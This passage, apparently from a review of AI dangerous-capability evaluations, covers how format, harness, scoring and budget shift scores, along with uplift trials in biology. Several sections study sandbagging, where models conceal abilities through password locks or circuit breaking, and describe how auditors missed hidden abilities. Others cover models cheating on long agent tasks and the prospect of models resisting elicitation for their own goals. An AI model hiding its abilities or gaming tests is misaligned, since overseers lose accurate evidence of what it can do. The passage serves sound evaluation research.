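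Discarding refusals and scoring only real attempts, as Harding and Sharadin propose, would not fix such a test, because a model that complies with 10 to 15% of 39 requests leaves only about four to six answers to score. If it gave five answers and all were wrong, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be 45%. The answered requests are also unlikely to be typical, because models probably comply more often with the milder ones.

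A better solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned several open Llama 3 models to comply with requests. The models refused much less often and kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. An evaluator could compare the two formats on such a version and attribute any difference to something other than refusal. Outside testers can do this with open models, but for most commercial models they need the developer's help.

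Even then, the comparison would be fair only if both formats used the same questions. The filter removed about nine tenths of the chemistry test and kept the questions that looked most dangerous, so the 39 requests may differ from the full set in difficulty as well as format.

### Training a model on several formats

If a model fails in one format because it has had little practice with it, more practice should bring its score in that format closer to its scores in the others. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on harmless questions. They took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and had AI models rewrite each one as a true/false, a fill-in and an open-ended question, with three wordings per format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the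 three wordings right. Human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 92% kept the intended answer.

Before any training, the model GLM4-9B solved 77% of the questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four. Luck accounts for much of the first figure. A model that guessed independently every time would solve half of the questions in the true/false format and about 16% in the four-option format, so it would solve 58% in at least one of the two. The second figure is more informative. GLM4-9B solved 25% of the questions in the fill-in format, so it got about half of those wrong in at least one other format.

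Liu's team then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of formats.

| Training | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 21 | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 27 | 12.1% |
| All four formats for 30% of questions, chosen at random | 51.6% | 30.7% | 21 | 17.0% |
| All four formats for every question | 52.7% | 34.2% | 18 | 19.6% |

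Training on all the formats made the model more consistent, but the gap between multiple choice and open answers narrowed only from 21 to 18 points. Some of that gap probably comes from lucky guesses, which training can't remove. If every question had four options and the untrained model guessed whenever it didn't know, guessing would account for 11 to 18 of the 21 points, depending on whether the model repeated its guess when the wording changed. Guessing actually contributed less than this, because one of the benchmarks offers up to ten options.

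Extra multiple-choice practice raised the multiple-choice score but left the open-ended score unchanged, widening the gap from 21 to 27 points. If an evaluator estimated the difficulty shift between the two formats from older models, the estimate would therefore be wrong for a new model trained heavily on multiple-choice questions.

Without extra training, the larger GLM4-32B solved 26% of the questions in all four formats, more than the 9B model solved with extra training. Full training raised the 32B model's score to 31%. Consistency across formats therefore seems to improve with both model size and training. But even after training, the 32B model solved only a third of the questions in all four formats, out of those it could solve in at least one.

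Liu and colleagues raised GLM4-9B's open-ended score from 27% to 34% with a single pass through the training data. Some of the increase may be new knowledge, since the training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, though they were different items. Some may be knowledge that the model already had but could not express in that format. Either way, a user who can fine-tune the model could get the same improvement. If a claim that a model lacks a capability covers users with access to a copy of the model, the evaluator should train the model on the format in question before concluding that it can't answer.

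### The same task with different software around the model

The format can change without the evaluator intending it. In the pre-registered part of the study, which included a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, Gringras compared a direct question with three kinds of harness on four safety tests, with 60,112 scored answers. One harness let the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. A third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into smaller ones, answer each separately and combine the results.

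With direct questioning, 75.9% of answers were safe on average. The first two harnesses each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for an equivalence test. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, and on TruthfulQA it lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

Records of the separate steps suggest that map-reduce lowered scores partly by leaving out the answer options. When it broke up a multiple-choice question, the smaller questions almost never included the options, although the final step still had them. Gringras found markers of options in half of the 150 original prompts, but in at most 4% of the prompts for any of the smaller steps. Much of the test had in effect become open-ended. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Llama 4 regained nothing, so missing options can't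 be the whole explanation.

The average again hid large differences between models on the sycophancy test. The map-reduce harness changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for the safety scores, which estimates how reliably they would rank the models if the harnesses and tests were different. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The estimate is based on five models. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and drops to 0.00 with the records that the study excluded. The data can't show whether a single combined safety score is nearly worthless or quite good, and Gringras argues that developers should therefore not base a release decision on one. The coefficient does not cover differences between formats.

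Better tools can matter far more than they did here. Project Naptime, which Google's security researchers published in 2024, gave language models some of the tools that a human bug hunter would use, including a debugger. One model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities rose from 5% to 71%. The models are long out of date, but the example is still useful because anyone who had stopped at 5% could have reported that the model was practically unable to find such bugs.

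In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task.

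Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, since every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what an OpenAI customer with the same features could achieve. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 80% on a similar test of a hazardous ability, the choice of harness would have decided whether the model crossed it.

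### The same answers with different scoring

An evaluator can change a model's score without running the model again. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it gives a final answer, and may name several options along the way. When Gringras's program took the last option named in each response instead of an earlier one, the model's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In another part of the project, a faulty search pattern created a 48-point gap in scores for facts about AI. Gringras found the error by reading the answers next to their scores.

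The results also depended on how refusals were scored. An early version of the study used a list of keywords to detect refusals. Gringras later replaced this with an AI judge and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, the measured rate at which intermediate steps leaked information was 39.3% with the keywords and 4.4% with the judge.

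Long agent tasks are harder to score because a model may reach the goal by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

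If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly but found an easier way, but if it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. When the question is whether a model lacks an ability, an attempt that ends in cheating is best treated as missing evidence about that ability. It may also be evidence of hacking ability, since finding a flaw in the test software is a kind of hacking.

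### The same model with a larger budget

Every evaluation limits how much the model may write and how often it may try. Gringras intended to allow 2,048 tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) for each answer from a harness, but a configuration error kept the limit at 1,024. The study excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit. The program that read the answers failed on 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers that came through a service where the limit applied, compared with 0.6% of those that came through two other services.

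These losses are small, but the questions were short. A limit that cuts off a few per cent of multiple-choice answers could end most attempts at a task that takes hours. Unless the evaluator records why each attempt stopped, the results don't show whether the model reached the limit or couldn't work out the next step.

More reasoning does not always help, either. On 200 questions, Gringras added an instruction to think step by step and changed nothing else in the prompt. The effect on five models ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.5. These models may already have reasoned as much as such questions require, so the result does not apply to tasks where each step depends on the last.

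Repeated attempts can have a much larger effect, since even a model with a 1% success rate will probably succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts. A user benefits from this only if they can recognise a success. This is easy when a program either breaks into a system or doesn't, but hard when a laboratory procedure takes weeks to try. Real attempts are also not fully independent, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

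An evaluator who claims that a model lacks a capability therefore has to state the budget used in the test. A score that stays at zero across several budgets is better evidence than a single zero, though a model can score zero on a long task until the budget is large enough to finish it. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has found no upper limit on what a user with more money could get from the model.

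### Which score gives the true level

A score depends on the whole evaluation procedure, including the format, harness, budget and scoring rule. Comparing two procedures shows how much their results differ, but not which result is closer to the model's ability.

One real success outweighs failures under other procedures, so Astra's 99.9% stands whatever it scored with the standard harness. An evaluator can use the highest score, but only after checking that the successes are real, because a high score can also come from guessing, cues in the answer options, a lenient judge or cheating. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because the midpoint between METR's 11 and 270 hours doesn't correspond to any way of using the model.

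The highest score measured so far may not be the highest the model can reach. On the vulnerability test, the original score of 5% gave no sign that 71% was possible, and the 71% likewise doesn't show what still better tools would have achieved. Comparing two procedures is least informative when the model fails under both, because the model may lack the ability or both procedures may miss it. Only a positive control run through the same procedures can distinguish between these explanations.

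## Experiments on models whose abilities are known beforehand

Researchers can test an evaluation on models whose abilities they already know. To make such models, they train a model to have an ability but not show it, or they keep a model from learning the ability. They use the models with the hidden ability to estimate sensitivity, or how often the evaluation detects an ability that is there. They use the others to estimate how often it reports an ability that isn't there, which is the false-alarm rate. They can't estimate either rate from an ordinary new model because nobody knows whether it has the ability.

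### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only if the prompt contained a certain password. Without it, they performed like a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could see how much of that performance an evaluator would recover without knowing the password.

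Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with hidden abilities in programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To recover these abilities, they mainly fine-tuned the models further on demonstrations, which are sample questions with good answers. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred. They suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. An evaluator who fine-tunes on a handful of multiple-choice questions and sees no improvement could therefore miss an ability that the same number of worked solutions would have revealed.

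In one variation, the model solved mathematics problems well in English but poorly in Spanish with plain-text formulas, so an evaluator who used only the Spanish version would have badly underrated its ability. A few correct Spanish demonstrations restored its performance, although it had seen none while the researchers were locking it.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. The locked models given demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the answers wrong, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because people may be unable to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this result weakened Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which had used demonstrations from an earlier version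 of Claude.

Demonstrations from one area sometimes restored the locked models' abilities in another. With 512 examples from one branch of mathematics, the models recovered in the other branches too. When a model had both programming and mathematics locked, demonstrations of one also restored the other, even if each had its own password. On MMLU, the strength of this effect varied by subject.

### Rewards in place of demonstrations

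If nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can check the answers, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, provided the model's visible performance was good enough to start with. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a right answer to learn from.

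Reinforcement learning is least reliable when the model starts with a score close to zero, because it then produces few correct solutions to reward. Out of 640 solutions, a model that gets 5% of problems right would produce about 32 correct ones, while a model that gets 0.1% right would usually produce none or one. A score close to zero is also the usual reason for thinking that a model lacks the ability. Training on mediocre demonstrations before using rewards often helped.

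### A blind test

Greenblatt's team knew that their models were concealing their true abilities, which is usually called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of testers had to find out which models were sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute ran this study with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two had a hidden ability, meaning they scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though they could have odd habits that made them look suspicious. The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. They missed one of the two hidden abilities and wrongly flagged all three benign models, so they were right about one model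 out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the testers found the hidden ability they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability. But it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had a hidden ability.

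That ambiguity matters less when an evaluator is trying to show that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator wants to know how well the model can do, and one example is unlikely to teach it a whole subject. If a benign model's score rises sharply after one example, its first score was probably too low for some innocent reason, such as unfamiliarity with the type of question.

Training on demonstrations from other tests did not reveal the hidden abilities, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Demonstrations from other areas did help in the 2024 experiment, but the model was also performing badly on purpose in those areas. Taylor and colleagues used tests on which the models were already doing their best, and training a model to give answers it would have given anyway probably changes very little. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on a harmless proxy task may therefore fail to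 bring out a hazardous ability.

The blind test also had too few models to give a useful estimate of sensitivity. Finding one hidden ability out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

### Methods that work on one model and fail on another

Later studies have found that fine-tuning is less dependable than the 2024 results suggest. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several elicitation methods on four versions of the model Mistral. Two were password-locked, and the other two had undergone circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. The table gives each version's accuracy after each method, with the spread over five runs for methods that change the model's parameters.

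| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 21.5% ± 11.0 | 55.2% ± 5.2 | 34.0% ± 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 17.8% ± 4.2 | 58.4% ± 2.3 | 29.4% ± 10.7 |
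| Changing selected attention heads | 52.3% ± 1.0 | 51.6% ± 1.7 | 57.1% ± 3.2 | 39.2% ± 5.8 |

Changing attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, was the only one of these four methods that worked reasonably well on all four models. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked best on the locked base model and almost as well as the best method on the locked instruction-tuned model, but it worked worst on both circuit-broken models. Results from fine-tuning the whole locked base model varied so much between runs that someone who ran it only once could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run.

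*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a method that alters a model's internal activity did about as well as fine-tuning. On three locked models from an earlier study that used questions from the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the difference between the scores with and without the password. If a model scored 25% when locked and 65% with the password, recovering 44% of the difference would raise its score to about 43%. An evaluator whose danger threshold was 50% would still report that the model lacked the ability.

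How sensitive a method is to hidden abilities depends on the kind of model it is used on. If fine-tuning a model doesn't improve its performance, that is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the same fine-tuning, with the same settings, has revealed a hidden ability in a similar model.

### Abilities that nobody hid

Ordinary prompts can also fail to reveal an ability that nobody tried to hide. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to learn that colour and size can vary independently.

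With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues also tested saved copies from earlier in training, either by prompting for a stronger blue than they wanted or by directly adjusting the model's internal representation of the colour. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onwards. For at least the next 2,000 steps, an evaluator using ordinary prompts would have concluded that the models couldn't combine the two properties.

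None of the methods worked before about 6,000 steps. When several quite different methods are known to start working at the same point, the failure of all of them is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than repeated failures with one prompt.

A model can also have an ability long before ordinary prompts elicit it. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the model apparently never learnt to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after 2 million training steps. Direct changes to its internal representation did produce them, and the success rate of this method rose at around 500,000 steps.

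These are simple image models, and Park and colleagues hypothesise that the same happens in generative models generally. But the experiments show that a prompt can fail to elicit an ability the model has, without any lock, refusal or deception. The models had learnt to vary the two properties before they learnt to connect that ability to the words or numbers in the prompt.

### Models that never learnt the material

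To measure false alarms, researchers need models that lack the knowledge being tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. The strong filter removed every document with two or more terms linked to hazardous biology, about 8% of the collection. The weak filter used a second check to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training. The models did about equally well on general tests, so the filtering had mainly affected their knowledge of hazardous biology.

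The team tested the unfiltered and filtered models on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The unfiltered model is the positive control, and the filtered models are the negative controls.

| Version of the test | Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
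| Shortcut questions | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Fill-in version | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Guessing would give 25% on each version. On the full multiple-choice test, the model with the strong filter scores almost 15 points above that. The usual correction for guessing would imply that it knows about 20% of the answers, but on the fill-in version it scores no better than chance.

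The options themselves explain much of the difference. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions, the models chose correctly 50 to 55% of the time. The team labelled the 405 questions that all three got right as shortcuts and removed them to create the robust subset. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full test, which is higher than either filtered model's score, and the correction for guessing would count 28% of the answers as known.

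Removing the shortcuts only partly solved the problem. The filtered models still scored about 34% on the robust subset, which is far too high to be chance with 868 questions. They may have used cues that only one or two of the larger models noticed, or general biology that the filter had left in. A little hazardous material probably got through the filter too, since its list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test on labelled documents.

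The shortcut questions also measure some knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the robust subset. In some shortcut questions, only one option is a true statement about biology, so a model that knows the subject can choose it without reading the question. Being answerable without the question is therefore a sign that an item is badly written, but a model may still need knowledge to answer it.

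### What the fill-in version adds

The fill-in version comes closest to giving the correct result for the filtered models. The evaluator shows the model the question without any options, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options, and the team dropped 197 questions that make no sense without them.

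However, this version is also harder. The unfiltered model learnt from the full collection but scores only 36.3%, about 11 points above chance. If an evaluator had decided in advance that a score below 35% shows a lack of the knowledge, this positive control would have cleared the threshold by only 1.3 points. On the full multiple-choice test, the same threshold would have wrongly classed both filtered models as having the knowledge. A threshold that suits one format can be badly wrong for another, and evaluators can discover this by testing both models known to have the knowledge and models known to lack it.

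The two formats also give different results for other models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored 52.4% on the robust subset, 9 points above O'Brien's unfiltered model. On the fill-in version, the two models scored almost the same, at 36.2% and 36.3%. Gemma may know more but be unable to show it without the answer options, or it may be better at multiple choice.

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filtered models did worse only because their training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with hazardous biology. Both models' scores on the robust subset rose by about 2 points, leaving a gap of almost 10 points between them, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the gap.

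### Fine-tuning as a test of whether knowledge is missing

A low score looks much the same whether a model never learnt something or has learnt it and doesn't use it. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments included circuit-broken versions of the unfiltered model, which did slightly worse than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions. An evaluator going by those scores would have concluded that the circuit-broken models knew the least.

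When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles about general subjects, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles don't contain the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have already had the knowledge. The filtered models also resisted training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more text than earlier studies had used.

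The choice of training text matters because training on the answers would raise any model's score. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) tries to remove hazardous facts from Llama 3.1 8B and then fine-tunes the model on different facts from the same field. If accuracy recovers on facts that were not in the new training data, the model probably hadn't lost them.

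But fine-tuning can also raise a score without restoring the capability being tested. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on cyber attacks where this fine-tuning had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other 7. With so few questions, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Some answers were also easy to guess from the wording. One question asked about the purpose of a program setting called "max_len", and the right answer was that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Fine-tuning may have made the model better at using such clues without bringing back any knowledge.

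In *Deep Ignorance*, directly manipulating the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in scores. Training them on documents with deliberately false biology often raised their scores too, although such documents shouldn't teach the right answers. In both cases, the researchers suspected that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the test. An evaluator who sees scores rise after fine-tuning should therefore check whether they also rise in a format without answer options.

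The formats may also measure different abilities. One method that Sondej and Yang tried made a model much less likely to produce the hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them in a list. They consider recognition much less harmful, though it could help someone who already has a few candidate answers.

The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Models that never learnt the material can therefore still use it when someone looks it up for them. A claim that a model lacks a capability, if based on tests without a search tool, would not hold for users who have such a tool, although these users could also read the passage themselves.

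### Whether artificial hiding is too easy to undo

Sensitivity measured on a password-locked model may overestimate sensitivity when an ordinary model fails to show an ability it has. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons. They had trained their models to do the task well with the password, so good answers were probably easier to elicit than they would be in an ordinary model. The lock was a simple rule, while a real model might fail for complicated reasons that vary with the context. In two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly improved the locked models, which suggests that the locks were fragile.

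The team also tested how much the method of locking matters, using models that applied a sequence of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that were locked later. All of them eventually recovered, but this was a toy task and the models had only 18 million parameters.

Deliberate hiding could be even harder to undo. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals might resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked model doesn't. But such a model might also reason about its plan in writing, where testers could read it, while the models in the blind test had no need to. Greenblatt's team did not try to imitate a developer who works to defeat elicitation, so fine-tuning that works on their models might fail on a model from such a developer.

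Overestimating an evaluation's sensitivity makes a null result look like stronger evidence than it is. If an evaluator started from even odds that the model had the ability and assumed a sensitivity of 0.9 when the true figure was 0.6, they would put the probability of the ability at 9% after a null result, instead of 29%.

The number of controls also limits what an evaluator can claim. If a method reveals the ability in 11 out of 11 models, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is only 76%. Showing that sensitivity is above 90% would take 29 out of 29. These figures also assume that the controls are independent and resemble the new model, but researchers usually make them from a few open models with the same kind of lock.

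## Trials with people, and where they disagree with question sets

In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Both groups can usually search the internet, because the aim is to measure what the model adds to the resources people already have. This format is the closest to misuse by real people, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. It is also well suited to testing claims about users with specified resources, because the researchers choose the participants and decide how much time, equipment and training they get.

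Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't help. If nobody succeeds without the model but someone does with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. The ratio works poorly when the baseline is high. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points to a trial in which Anthropic set a fivefold uplift as a threshold for concern, although the internet group scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so no model could reach the threshold if scores stop at 100%.

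### OpenAI's trial of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial with 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also got GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse hazardous questions. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks about creating a biological threat, and a specialist scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

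OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It had used the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers run many tests, to reduce the chance of a false positive. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there are 50 possible comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

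The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the trial needed no correction because it had one obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have slightly better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on every task. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. A split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

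Marcus's stronger argument is that a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. With 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large differences, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also noted that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, while standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. Even without the correction, the trial would not have shown whether the model made an attack more likely, because nobody knew how many extra points of accuracy that would take.

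The choice of participants can matter as much as the statistics. Walsh (2024) describes a similar trial by the RAND Corporation, in which 15 teams planned attacks and access to a chatbot made no significant difference. Partway through, RAND added a group with a lot of experience of language models, and their average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. They were also good at reading the academic literature, so skill with chatbots may not explain their higher score. Still, a null result from inexperienced users is weak evidence that a chatbot wouldn't help experienced ones.

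### 153 novices in a laboratory

Both of those trials scored written answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect hazardous requests. The five tasks used harmless substitutes but together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

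The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates were 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

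The other results mostly favour the models. Participants with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, which 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The group with models also finished it about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These steps are not independent, since someone who gives up early is missing from every later step, but the results suggest that the models helped people get started and keep going.

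### What the trial can rule out

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a lower chance of success, no effect, and more than double the chance of success.

For the three core tasks, the simple ratio of success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17% succeed with a model. The trial therefore doesn't establish that mid-2025 models gave novices no useful help.

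For novices like these using these AI models, the results exclude a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter. The results don't exclude a doubling. If models made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 730 novices, almost five times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

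A fivefold margin may be too generous. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a developer who adopted the fivefold margin would accept any smaller uplift.

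### Question sets from the same period

Written tests had suggested that the models would be much more useful. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on these questions. Ho and Berg found that models had also passed the expert baseline on most public biology benchmarks. They think that a poor score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous.

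Whether a study tests models or people doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with models from about the same period. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, and 47 with a science background and programming experience did the longer coding tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

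On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices. Even so, models helped novices a great deal in answering questions and much less, if at all, in getting results in the laboratory.

Other trials don't resolve the difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which three of five novices with OpenAI's o1 completed a laboratory task at the first attempt, compared with one of five who had only the internet. A gap at least that large in o1's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

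Anthropic has run trials in which people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues reports an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one trial, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 in the next, which was not. For Claude Opus 4, the uplift in the second trial was 2.5. The review gives no sample sizes for either trial, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is chance.

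### Why the results differ

One explanation is that question sets miss hands-on skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. While Romero-Severson and colleagues were preparing their pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could handle audio and video repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

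The results for individual tasks only partly fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models helped least with a task that involved analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials, where they often gave wrong answers. These were errors in written work, so a better question set could have caught them.

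Novices may also have struggled to get useful help from the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On one test, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with models scored 42.2%. Novices may not recognise wrong answers, or may reject right ones.

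Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this result is too uncertain to rule out poor elicitation as the explanation. The interval for the effect runs from lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds, and people who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

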